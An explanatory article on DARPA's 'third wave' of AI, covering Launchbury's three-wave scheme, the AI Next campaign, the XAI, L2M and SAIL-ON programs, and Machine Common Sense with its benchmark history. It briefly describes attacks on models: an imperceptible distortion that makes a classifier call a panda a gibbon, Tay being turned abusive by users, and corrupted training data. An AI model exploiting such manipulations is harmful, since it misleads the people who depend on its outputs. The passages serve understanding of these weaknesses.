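# DARPA's "third wave" of AI: the search for machines that reason in context

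## The three waves and what the third was meant to do, 2015 to 2018

In about 2015, John Launchbury, a computer scientist at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), divided the past and expected future of artificial intelligence into three waves. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, has no laboratories of its own and pays universities and companies to do the work. In the first wave, human experts wrote rules and computers reasoned from them. In the second, computers learned statistical patterns from large data sets. The third wave, which DARPA called "contextual adaptation", still lay mostly in the future. Machines would build explanatory models, which represent how something arises or works, and use them to recognise their situation and adjust to it. In September 2018 the agency made this the stated aim of AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion.

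### Where the scheme came from

Launchbury joined DARPA in 2014 and became director of its Information Innovation Office in September 2015. He says in Galois' *John Launchbury* (2023), a notice from the software company he founded, that he started talking about three waves in 2015. He wanted a way to understand the burst of new work in machine learning and to show where his office's projects fitted.

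The idea circulated in government before it reached the public. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, used it in a speech on 2 May 2016. According to Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016), she hoped for machines that could explain themselves, tell people their limitations, help to build causal models, and apply what they had learned in one domain to another. She also presented the waves in a set of undated slides. That October the scheme entered federal policy through the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Launchbury sat on the task force behind the plan, though the Council wrote only of a "possible third wave". The video that made the scheme well known came later, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reposted it on 22 February 2017.

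### Four abilities

DARPA compared the waves on four abilities, which Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, defined briefly. To perceive is to take in rich, complex and subtle information. To learn is to do so within an environment, to abstract is to create new meanings, and to reason is to plan and decide. Launchbury went through the ratings in his talk, which survives in writing as Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. In words, they come to this:

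| | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | Poor | None | None | Strong, within a narrow domain |
| Second wave | Strong | Strong | No real advance | Minimal |
| Third wave (expected) | Through its own models | From few examples | Some | With its own models |

These were judgements, and Launchbury described no test behind them. Abstraction is the vaguest of the four. He explained it as taking knowledge from one level and applying it at another. Opus Research (2017), which follows the digital assistant market, took it to mean adapting to new situations and understanding context. A reader commenting on the blog Interweave Consulting (2017) noticed that DARPA's slide gave even the third wave a middling rating for abstraction.

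Launchbury's example of the first wave was TurboTax, an American program for filling in tax returns. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into if-then rules, and the program applies them to the facts of one person's income. This reasoning is exact and easy to follow, but the program can't learn, and it has no information about the world beyond what its user enters in the forms.

The limits of the approach showed in 2004, when DARPA invited teams to race driverless cars over roughly 140 miles of desert in California and Nevada. None got further than eight miles. Prabhakar noted that the cars followed their satellite waypoints accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there. Launchbury gave the example of a dark shape ahead that might be a rock or a shadow. A year later five cars completed the course. Teams had begun to use probabilistic methods that learned to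 identify drivable ground from large amounts of sensor data. In a sidebar to *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), Sebastian Thrun, who worked on Stanford University's winning car, Stanley, credited its success to an emphasis on machine learning.

### How a neural network separates things

Most of the second wave's successes came from neural networks, which Launchbury called "spreadsheets on steroids". He explained them using geometry. A 28-by-28-pixel grey picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 brightness values, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. In that space, pictures of real things gather in clumps, which mathematicians call manifolds. Pictures of the digit 1 lie in one clump and pictures of the digit 2 in another. The clumps are hard to separate because they curve around each other. Launchbury illustrated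 this with two spiral arms wound together on a flat page, which no straight line can divide.

A network pulls the spiral arms apart in layers. Each layer takes the coordinates *x* of a point and computes new ones, in the standard form *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The table of numbers *W* stretches and turns the space, *b* shifts it, and the fixed function *f* bends or squashes it, for instance by setting every negative value to zero. Without the bending, all the layers together would amount to a single stretch and the arms would stay entwined. After perhaps twenty layers, the arms are far enough apart for a simple cut to separate them.

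Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. It starts with random values, which give a wrong answer. A procedure compares that answer with the right one, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. Launchbury spoke of doing this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

The result is a very good boundary between clumps, but it need not contain anything that a person would recognise as knowledge of what a two or a panda is. Launchbury illustrated this with three failures. A captioning system described a picture of a small child with a toothbrush as a young boy holding a baseball bat. An engineer worked backwards through a vision system's calculations to design a faint distortion, then added it to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked unchanged to people, but the system now classified it as a gibbon with 99% certainty. The third failure was Tay, a chatbot that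 Microsoft put on Twitter and withdrew within 24 hours, after users had sent it abuse and it had begun to produce abuse in return. Launchbury called the second wave "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

The panda and toothbrush examples concern what a network has learned, while Tay is about who controls the data. Even a system with excellent explanatory models might go wrong if strangers chose the data it learned from.

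### The cat and the handwritten digit

Launchbury made most of his case for a third wave with two examples. In one, someone shows a second-wave classifier a picture of a cat and asks why it gave that answer. The only true answer is that "cat" had the highest probability at the end of the calculation. Launchbury wanted the system to answer that the animal has ears, paws and fur, and that those features led to the conclusion. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* drew the same contrast between a present-day system that returned "cat" with a probability of 0.93 and a future one that listed fur, whiskers and claws and pointed to a telling part of the picture, so that the user could judge when the system would succeed or fail. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, used a military example in his slides (Highnam 2018), in which the machine identifies a Russian tank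 and gives its rounded front fender as the reason.

A machine's explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it and still be false, as the Interweave Consulting blog pointed out. People also cite fur and shape when they explain how they recognised a cat, but they have no access to the processing in their visual cortex. Their reasons are a higher-level story, only loosely tied to what happened in the brain. A machine could likewise produce a fluent list of features that had little to do with its calculation.

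The handwriting example deals with the appetite for data. A second-wave system needs 50,000 to 100,000 sample characters to read digits well, whereas a child may need one or two. Launchbury described a system that starts from a model of how a hand moves across a page. It works in roughly these steps:

1. Someone shows the system how the hand forms each digit: this is how to make a zero, this is how to make a one.
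2. A new character arrives as an image.
3. The system takes its model of a four and checks how closely the result of those movements would resemble the image, then does the same with its model of a nine, and so on.
4. It chooses the digit whose movements best account for the marks.

A slanted four and a hurried four look different as pixels, but much the same hand movements produce both. Because the system models those movements, it needs only one or two examples and does not have to learn every way a four can vary from pictures alone. The model is explanatory because it represents how the marks were made. It also gives the system a way to handle handwriting unlike any in its examples.

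In this example, though, people supply the most valuable part, the knowledge that characters are produced by moving hands. Launchbury hoped third-wave systems would themselves learn over time how to structure such models, use them to perceive the world and to reason, and perhaps begin to abstract from them. He added that "a whole lot of work" remained.

### Five demands

Between 2016 and 2018 DARPA's leaders described the third wave in slightly different terms on each occasion. Put together, their descriptions yield five things that a third-wave machine should be able to do:

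- Learn from few examples, as in the handwriting case.
- Adapt to new situations. Prabhakar's slides have systems that learn and reason as they meet new tasks, and in her speech she added the transfer of knowledge between domains.
- Explain its decisions in terms that people can use, including when it is likely to fail.
- Have common sense. Defense One (2018) gave a plain illustration: an algorithm could name the breed of a dog in the street but not tell whether the dog needed food and water to live.
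- Communicate naturally with people, and not only through code or fixed commands.

Common sense became central to the third wave only later, by March 2019. The short definition in Prabhakar's slides does not mention it, and Gunning placed it among the challenges that remained for AI. Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, told a Senate subcommittee that the "real breakthrough" would not come until machines could acquire common sense. His colleague John Everett told a group of journalists that DARPA was looking at developing a program that could understand it. The National Press Foundation's article about that session, *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon’s Next-Generation Technology*, illustrates the difficulty with a household robot told to "pick up the living room", an order that a person knows refers to the toys on the floor.

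The five demands all concern what a machine can do, and the explanatory model is a claim about how it would do it. DARPA treated the demands and the model as a package, but the demands don't logically require the model, and a machine might meet several of them by some other means.

### AI Next

Steven Walker, by then DARPA's director, unveiled the campaign on 7 September 2018 at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. In its announcement, DARPA (2018) promised more than $2 billion over several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* quotes Walker on a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" covering all of the agency's AI investments. Spread evenly, Walker's figure comes to about $400 million a year, or about 12% of the $3.4 billion the president had requested for DARPA for 2019. Both the campaign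 and the sum covered existing programs as well as new ones, so not all of the money was new.

Only part of the AI Next campaign was for the third wave. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page lists five areas. Under "new capabilities", the agency would apply AI to defence problems such as analysing cyberattacks, detecting fraudulent images, controlling prosthetic limbs and speeding up the approval of software. "Robust AI" meant finding out how systems fail. "Adversarial AI" dealt with deception through altered inputs, like the panda picture, or corrupted training data. "High performance AI" covered work on faster hardware that used less power and on ways to train with far fewer labelled examples. Explanation and common sense belonged to the fifth area, "next generation AI".

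Highnam told the senators that the campaign would give second-wave technology firmer foundations, apply it aggressively, and explore the third wave. "We haven't completed the second wave", he told reporters that July, according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019). When the campaign launched, DARPA had more than 20 programs that aimed beyond second-wave learning and more than 60 that applied AI in some capacity. Programs on explanation and lifelong learning were already running, and one on machine common sense followed in October.

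DARPA had a faster channel for riskier ideas, the Artificial Intelligence Exploration program, which it opened in July 2018. C4ISRNET (2019) reported that awards were worth up to $1 million each. A project could start within three months of DARPA's call for proposals, and its researchers then had 18 months to establish whether the concept was feasible. DARPA has since marked the whole AI Next campaign as complete.

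### Two criticisms

*Third Wave AI?*, a Conscious Entities blog post about DARPA's plans for a third wave, criticizes the three-wave scheme as an account of AI's history, calling it "a bit of a rhetorical trick". The post argues that the scheme groups very different approaches together and leaves out the dead ends and years of disappointment. This makes a third wave look inevitable, with only when it will come and who will build it left to settle.

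Launchbury never held that one wave replaces another. He said first-wave methods had just proved their worth in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, where programs searched computer code for security flaws. He thought neither wave was sufficient alone and wanted to combine them. This answers the complaint about inevitable succession better than the complaint about lumping different methods together. Prabhakar, for example, classed the Go-playing program AlphaGo as statistical learning, although it also searched ahead through possible moves, much as older chess programs did. The third category is even looser. One commenter at Interweave Consulting expected something like it to succeed "if only because the concept is drawn so loosely". The five demands are easier to test because they are much more specific than the label.

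The blog's author also questioned whether machines should have to explain themselves. Chess computers have found strategies that work but are too intricate for any person to grasp, and requiring explanations could rule out useful methods like these. The objection is fair for a chess program but weaker when a soldier must decide whether to act on a machine's identification of a tank.

A second criticism concerns what the machines were for. DARPA said it wanted to turn computers from tools into "partners", even "colleagues". Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined 7,187 documents from Defense Department funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. They were studying the calls rather than Launchbury's scheme, but they found similar language there under the name "human-machine teaming". They argue that this language reassures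 people that humans will stay in control of weapons, while the calls seek more autonomy for machines as a condition of good teamwork. They also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which the writers of a call praise a technology, name an obstacle, and use the obstacle to justify more funding. Prabhakar's title, *Powerful But Limited*, follows the same pattern.

DARPA was open about the military purpose. Highnam told the senators that third-wave systems would help people make better decisions in complex battles where time is short, and would let unmanned systems carry out critical missions "with high degrees of autonomy". So the criticism is right about the aim, and researchers who took the money had reason to weigh it. But the criticism does not show that the technical problems were invented, because whether a machine can learn from two examples, or give a true account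 of its decision, does not depend on who funds the research. The panda picture would fool a civilian system too, and Prabhakar used such failures to argue that the armed forces should not yet trust AI in some roles.

The second-wave systems in Launchbury's talk each served a single problem domain, whereas engineers train a foundation model once on very broad data and people then use it for many tasks. The main kind is the large language model, which learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text.

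## Programs on explanation, lifelong learning and novelty, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2023 DARPA ran three programs that each addressed part of the third wave. Explainable AI (XAI) aimed to produce machines that could explain their decisions. Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) and the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) both focused on adaptation. L2M systems had to learn one new task after another, while SAIL-ON agents had to cope when a task they already knew changed without warning.

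### Explainable AI

XAI started in May 2017 on a four-year schedule. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) divides the work into three strands: building explainable models, designing interfaces to present the explanations, and finding out what makes an explanation work for people. Eleven teams from universities and companies worked on both models and interfaces. A twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

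The teams could make a model explainable in three ways. They could alter a neural network so that its parts stood for things people can name. Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could call an object a bicycle because it had both. They could use a more structured model, such as a list of rules or a map of causes and effects. Or they could leave the network as it was and experiment on it from outside to build a simpler model that approximated its behaviour. DARPA thought that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, though it illustrated this trade-off with a sketched graph that plotted no data.

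The psychologists supplied a chain of effects to measure. An explanation should improve the user's mental model of how the system works and when it fails. A better mental model should improve the user's work and lead to "appropriate trust", which means relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. The evaluation plan compared people who received full explanations with people who received partial ones or none, and with people who used a conventional system.

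### From input to explanation

Charles River Analytics, with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, built a system called CAMEL, short for "causal models to explain learning". Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe how it explained an agent that played part of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemies. A human player could command both groups or hand one to the agent. The explanation came about like this:

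1. The agent, which had learned by trial and error to earn rewards, took in the state of the game and gave an order, such as to attack a particular square.
2. The researchers changed one thing in the game, held everything else constant, and recorded how the agent responded.
3. From many such experiments they built a second model. It linked conditions that a player could name, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map, to the agent's orders.
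4. After the game, the player chose one of the agent's actions from a timeline. CAMEL used the second model to work out which changes in conditions would have led to a different order.
5. The screen named the conditions that mattered and highlighted them on a replay. In one case the agent had attacked square B3 because of the number of enemies in the top half and the health of the marines.

This method offers some protection against fluent but false explanations, because the reasons come from experiments on the agent. But many different changes would usually have altered the order, and the software must pick a few to show. Druce and colleagues borrow a philosophers' example in which the flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure sounds like an explanation. They had no general way to automate the choice of which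 changes to show.

In the final user study, CAMEL's explanations improved both the players' mental models and their scores with the agent. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement in either without explanations. The players had each spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II, and they first had to stop expecting the agent to behave like the computer opponents in commercial games.

An earlier failure better illustrates the limits of second-wave learning. The team had begun with an agent for Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board of paths while dodging enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to turn down side paths at the last moment to escape, but CAMEL could not produce sensible explanations for its play. After much debugging, the researchers suspected that the agent was at fault. When they removed enemies, marked parts of the board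 as already visited, or moved the player elsewhere, its score fell sharply. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule that anyone could explain. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who cannot say what he would have done in a different scene because "the script didn't cover any other situations".

They then tested whether other learning methods did better. In CartPole, a simulated balancing task, they varied the starting positions far more widely than in training. One method kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92% of tests, compared with 82% for the method behind the Amidar agent. They also tried MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict ahead. MuZero was the best of the three at balancing for up to 50 steps, which was as far ahead as they had set it to predict, but came second over the full 500. These results modestly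 support DARPA's belief in models, but the team lacked the resources to make MuZero predict further or to run it on the harder games.

### What the user studies found

According to Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the XAI teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants by July 2021. About 10,800 of them did an experiment on their own, for instance on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

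People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave no explanation. This is the weakest finding, since people may like explanations that don't help them. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, which is when a soldier or doctor would most want them. But reading them took effort, which could make users perform worse.

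Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained each answer with examples from its training. Radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. The explanations served their purpose of conveying how the algorithm behaved, but a doctor also needs to know whether to trust its answer.

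Some of the tools also proved useful to engineers. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, but they are evidence against the worry that making a model explainable must reduce its accuracy. Berkeley also built a self-driving system that accepted advice as written rules. Accepting advice raised users' trust much more than explanations alone did, and Turek reports that it also improved safety.

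### Lifelong learning and catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns a second task often forgets how to do the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts all the network's numerical values to reduce its error on the current examples. If those examples all come from a new task, nothing preserves the values the old task depended on. Sur, Daniels and colleagues note in *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy* (2022) that merely adding a new category of object to a classifier can cause it. Freezing the old values would protect the old task, but the network then couldn't learn much that is new. This trade-off between keeping old skills and gaining new ones is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

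Their system, developed in an L2M project led by SRI International, dealt with the dilemma by alternating between "wake" and "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, one learner practised the current task in StarCraft II. In the sleep phase, a second learner trained on that recent experience mixed with a generative model's imitations of earlier experience, so it kept practising the old tasks while learning the new one. When the next task began, the second learner advised the first, choosing more than 80% of the moves at the start and less than 20% by the middle of the learning period. This let the first learner draw on old skills without depending on them.

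DARPA needed a way to compare lifelong learning systems across very different tasks. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) set out five measures, two of which correspond to the two sides of the dilemma.

*Performance maintenance* is the average of these differences, taken over later tests and then over tasks:

score on a task in a later test − score just after the system last trained on it

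*Forward transfer* from task A to task B, which the system has not yet practised, is a ratio:

score on B after learning A ÷ score on B before learning A

The other three measure whether learning a new task helps with an old one (backward transfer), and how the system's performance and learning speed compare with those of a system trained on only one task.

Suppose a system learns to drive a car and then a motorcycle. Before any training, it scores 10 out of 100 on the motorcycle. After learning the car, it scores 80 on the car and 15 on the motorcycle. After it learns the motorcycle too, its score on the car drops to 60. Forward transfer is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5, and anything above 1 passes. Performance maintenance is 60 − 80, or −20, and anything below 0 fails. Forward transfer can mislead when the starting score is low, because a small gain then produces a large ratio. Here the system passes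 although it still rides the motorcycle very badly.

### What L2M's systems kept and lost

Five groups took part in the evaluation, each in its own simulated world. The University of Pennsylvania's system recognised and searched for furniture in realistic homes. Teledyne's system identified emergency vehicles and traffic equipment from a drone, HRL Laboratories' system drove a car and a motorcycle through traffic, and SRI's system played StarCraft II. Argonne National Laboratory's system explored L2Explorer, a landscape built for such tests, in which researchers could swap objects, change their colours and alter the rewards. In the paper *L2Explorer*, Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) warn that learning one task may not help a machine learn another, even if the two look alike to a person.

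Across 18 configurations, with five measures each, these systems met the thresholds in 52 of 90 cases, though a caption in the same paper gives the figure as 45 of 85. They met the threshold for forward transfer, or using old skills to get a start on new tasks, in 13 configurations. They met the one for performance maintenance, or keeping old skills intact, in only 3.

Neither number is a clean success rate. The 18 configurations include early versions and versions from which researchers had deliberately removed a part. Some of the transfer was easy to achieve, because four of SRI's six StarCraft tasks and variants involved combat, and the group expected even an ordinary learner to carry skills among those four. But the standard for maintenance was severe. Baker and colleagues describe it as perfection, because any average loss counted as a failure. HRL's driving system failed in one scenario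 with a score of −0.24, which is not a catastrophic loss.

The systems improved during the program. The performance maintenance score of Pennsylvania's furniture-finding system rose from −60.1 to −14.0 and then to 4.4 over three evaluations, after the group replaced a method that rewarded curiosity with one designed to limit forgetting. The last version performed at only 88% of the level of single-task specialists.

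HRL's results complicate the idea of a simple trade-off between stability and plasticity. In one scenario, its system was given the tasks in short, shuffled sessions. When the group cut the strength of a component that protected old memories to a tenth, performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, probably because the system had been protecting skills it had only half learned. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the system's learning speed relative to a specialist's fell by about half.

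Baker's team also planned a sixth measure, which was meant to track how quickly a system returned to its earlier performance after a drop. They dropped it partly because some systems never recovered.

### Changing the rules without warning

SAIL-ON dealt with changes that leave no time for retraining, whereas an L2M system had time to practise each new task. When DARPA (2019) announced SAIL-ON, the program's manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of chess rules changing mid-game. The board might grow, or rooks might start to move like bishops. In GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*, he says a machine must then recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world.

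The program defined novelty relative to the agent. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a set of physical reasoning tests, a situation is novel if it violates a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the external world. The same event may therefore be novel to one machine and routine to another. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight types of novelty that the program settled on, again using chess. A new object might be an extra column on the board, while a new event might be the return of captured pieces after a delay.

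Ten teams built agents and six others devised the tests, in settings that included Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. DARPA kept the two groups apart because researchers who test their own agents know what surprises are coming and can unintentionally design the agents to handle them.

In the Monopoly test, for example, each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard computer players. At some point the evaluators introduced a change, such as new rents or a different order of properties, and kept it for the remaining games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent entered in the test that looked only one move ahead. The agent scored each possible position by adding up values for its property, the rent it could expect soon, the rent it could expect later, and its chances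 of completing a set. The rents and dice odds used in that sum were adjustable, so when the agent detected a change in one of them, it substituted the new number and kept playing.

The table gives a selection of the results. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change.

| Change to the game | Changes detected | Games won | Games won by best rival entry |
|---|---|---|---|
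| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Attributes, such as rents (hard) | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Layout, such as the position of properties (hard) | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| New kinds of object or action (easy) | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New kinds of object or action (hard) | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |

The agent beat its rivals in almost every category, but it had been 13 points ahead before anything changed, so much of its lead came from being better at ordinary Monopoly. It correctly detected fewer than a third of the hard layout changes and still won over 80% of those games. It detected almost half of the hard changes that added new kinds of object or action, but its win rate collapsed. The agent's design may explain the difference, though the evaluators kept the exact changes secret. The agent could handle a new value for something its makers had already included in the sum, such as a rent, but a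 new kind of thing might have no place there.

Holder and colleagues, who include Senator, report that elsewhere in the program, too, how well an agent coped with a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents were unaffected because their methods never relied on the thing that changed. Characterising a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it either. These results raise doubts about Senator's list, in which each step prepares for the next, and about DARPA's larger assumption that a machine adapts by using an explanatory model. They do not refute the assumption, since the agents' descriptions of the changes may have been too poor to use.

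SAIL-ON held three major evaluations before it ended in 2023. Holder and colleagues report lessons but no program-wide scores. They concede that secret tests make it hard for outside reviewers to verify the results.

### One ability at a time

In each of the three programs, DARPA isolated one ability within contextual adaptation and measured it, mostly in games and simulators. This made failures easier to locate. For example, a single overall score for L2M would have hidden that systems benefited from their old skills even as they lost them.

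Explanation, lifelong learning and handling novelty depend on one another. Charles River could not explain its Amidar agent because the agent could not handle a slightly altered board, a problem closer to SAIL-ON's subject. SRI's StarCraft system forgot less when it entered its sleep phase after detecting a change of task than when it did so on a fixed schedule, though the scores varied widely between runs. SAIL-ON went furthest towards combining the abilities. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and a military one, and to describe the changes in an agreed language.

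People also supplied much of the knowledge in these systems, as they had in Launchbury's handwriting example. They chose the concepts that CAMEL used in its explanations and wrote the sum that the Monopoly agent adjusted.

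## Machine Common Sense: tests for infants and tests for adults, 2018 to 2026

In October 2018 DARPA opened Machine Common Sense, a program to give machines the everyday knowledge that people had so far supplied by hand. The solicitation, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), calls the lack of such knowledge "perhaps the most significant barrier" between the narrow AI of the time and more general, human-like AI.

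DARPA used "common sense" to mean a general grasp of how physical things behave, a basic understanding of why people act as they do, and the ordinary facts that an adult knows. It lets a person say at once whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, or understand that the canyon was not in the air in "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York." According to the solicitation, a machine without common sense can't understand its surroundings, behave sensibly in unforeseen situations, talk naturally with people or learn from new experience. These abilities cover most of what DARPA wanted from the third wave, so the agency was treating common sense as a foundation for its other demands.

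Common sense is hard to teach to machines because people rarely state what everyone knows. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, calling common sense "the dark matter of artificial intelligence".

*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) reviews two of the largest earlier attempts to collect common sense. Cyc was a 35-year effort to write it down in formal logic, but its sharply defined concepts never quite matched the looser ones that people use. NELL had been reading the web continuously since January 2010 and had gathered 120 million "beliefs", such as which team had won a hockey trophy. It could look up answers but do little reasoning with them. Gunning suspected that both systems lacked concepts rooted in seeing and moving. For example, a person asked whether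 an elephant can fit through a door probably runs a quick mental simulation of the animal and the door.

### Two strands and their yearly targets

DARPA pursued two strategies at once. Teams in the infant strand were to build models that learn from experience and match an 18-month-old child's understanding of objects, places and agents, meaning anything that acts to reach a goal. Teams in the question strand were to build a service that learns "from reading the Web, like a research librarian" and answers everyday questions as well as an average American adult. Both strands allowed any mixture of rules, probabilities and neural networks.

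The infant strand had three levels of difficulty. At the level of prediction, a model watched a scene and signalled whether the next event was surprising. At the level of experience learning, it met a new object, agent or place and had to learn its properties. Problem solving required it to act. DARPA set these targets:

| Year | Infant strand: prediction | Infant strand: experience learning | Infant strand: problem solving | Question strand |
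|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | – | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

The infant columns show the share of developmental milestones at which a model matches human performance. The last column shows the share of questions a model had to answer correctly in each of five question sets. DARPA said the targets would not be the main reason to continue or stop funding a team.

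The early targets for answering questions were low. The question set on physical objects, later known as PIQA, has only two answer choices per question, so guessing would have met the first year's target.

### How language models overtook the question strand

The Allen Institute supplied the question sets, but had finished only one, SWAG, when DARPA published the solicitation on 19 October 2018. To answer each of SWAG's 113,000 questions, a person or model reads a sentence from a video caption and picks the most plausible of four endings. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the set, report in *SWAG* (2018) that their best model chose correctly 59.2% of the time, while five crowd workers answering together reached 88%.

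On 11 October, eight days before the solicitation, Google researchers had posted *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a language model of the same name. They took about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, hid 15% of the words and word fragments, and trained a neural network to guess them from the text on both sides. They then trained the network briefly on SWAG. The network read the opening sentence with each of the four endings, scored each pair, and chose the ending with the highest score.

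BERT answered 86.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.0% for a human expert and 88.0% for the five crowd workers, though the human figures came from only 100 questions. Before the program began, a language model with no readable repository of common sense had already passed DARPA's fourth-year target on the only test set that existed.

Zellers and colleagues then investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. In *HellaSwag* (2019), they report that BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat the older system's best score, but more than 16,000 to approach human performance. BERT therefore seems to have gained useful knowledge from pretraining but also learned a good deal from SWAG itself, possibly including patterns left by the program that wrote the wrong endings.

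HellaSwag was their harder replacement. A stronger language model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that a model rated likely but a person would find absurd. People scored about 95% and the best models of the day less than 50%. WinoGrande, also from 2019, gives a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, as in this invented example: "The book would not fit in the bag because the ___ was too small." A reader has to know something about books and bags to choose.

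*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) describes a model built on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers trained it on Rainbow, a collection of six common-sense question sets, and then refined it on each set. By March 2021 UNICORN had scored 93.9% on HellaSwag, 90.1% on physical questions, 87.3% on choosing the likeliest explanation, 86.6% on WinoGrande and 83.2% on social behaviour. The program was then in its second year, when DARPA's target was 60%, and all of these scores exceeded the 80% target for year four. One of DARPA's five tests, a set of questions about images, was not part of Rainbow, so UNICORN was not tested on it.

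In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, level with people. Its prompt included ten sample questions, and OpenAI said the model had not been trained on HellaSwag. The score left almost no room for the test to measure further progress, although developers of smaller models still use it.

### Shortcuts and flawed questions

Critics doubted from the start that such scores showed common sense. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) examined SWAG and an older test that resembled WinoGrande. It found that SWAG's wrong endings differed from the right ones in structure and quality, so a model could pick the better-written ending without understanding the situation.

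Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, make the most detailed case against HellaSwag. They had a language model inspect all 10,042 public test questions and checked a sample of its judgements against two people's. The model found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, and an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85.1%. One such ending, about improving a car seat, lists "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In 8% of the questions, more than one ending was acceptable.

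They then removed the opening text and showed ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored about 84% with the opening and 62% without it, while guessing would give 25%. The models often gave the same wrong answers both times, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the test.

A model may choose the same ending with and without the opening even if it uses the opening, because a sensible ending can look sensible either way. Qwen still scored 22 points higher with the opening than without it. Chizhov and colleagues concede that HellaSwag is somewhat informative about a model's general ability, but they object to treating the score as a measure of common sense.

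In the same check, Gemma 3, a Google model, scored 86.4% on PIQA with the questions and 77.1% without them, so PIQA has much of the same weakness. On WinoGrande its score fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because the answers are single words that give no basis for choosing on their own. UNICORN's 86.6% on WinoGrande is therefore better evidence of common sense than its higher score on HellaSwag, though a model could still exploit patterns within the sentences.

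Researchers have designed newer tests to avoid these faults. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues wrote a program that generates short stories and questions about the physical and social events in them. Their 147 human participants generally did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, especially on questions about what an object could be used for and what a character intended. The result suggests that near-human scores on the older tests overstated the models' abilities. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, since these four date from 2024 and early 2025 and three are small versions.

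### Measuring surprise

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look. When a toy disappears behind a screen and the screen then lifts to reveal nothing, infants tend to look longer than when the toy is still there. Psychologists take the longer look as a sign that the event broke an expectation. The method, called violation of expectation, also works on machines that can output a number for how implausible a scene is.

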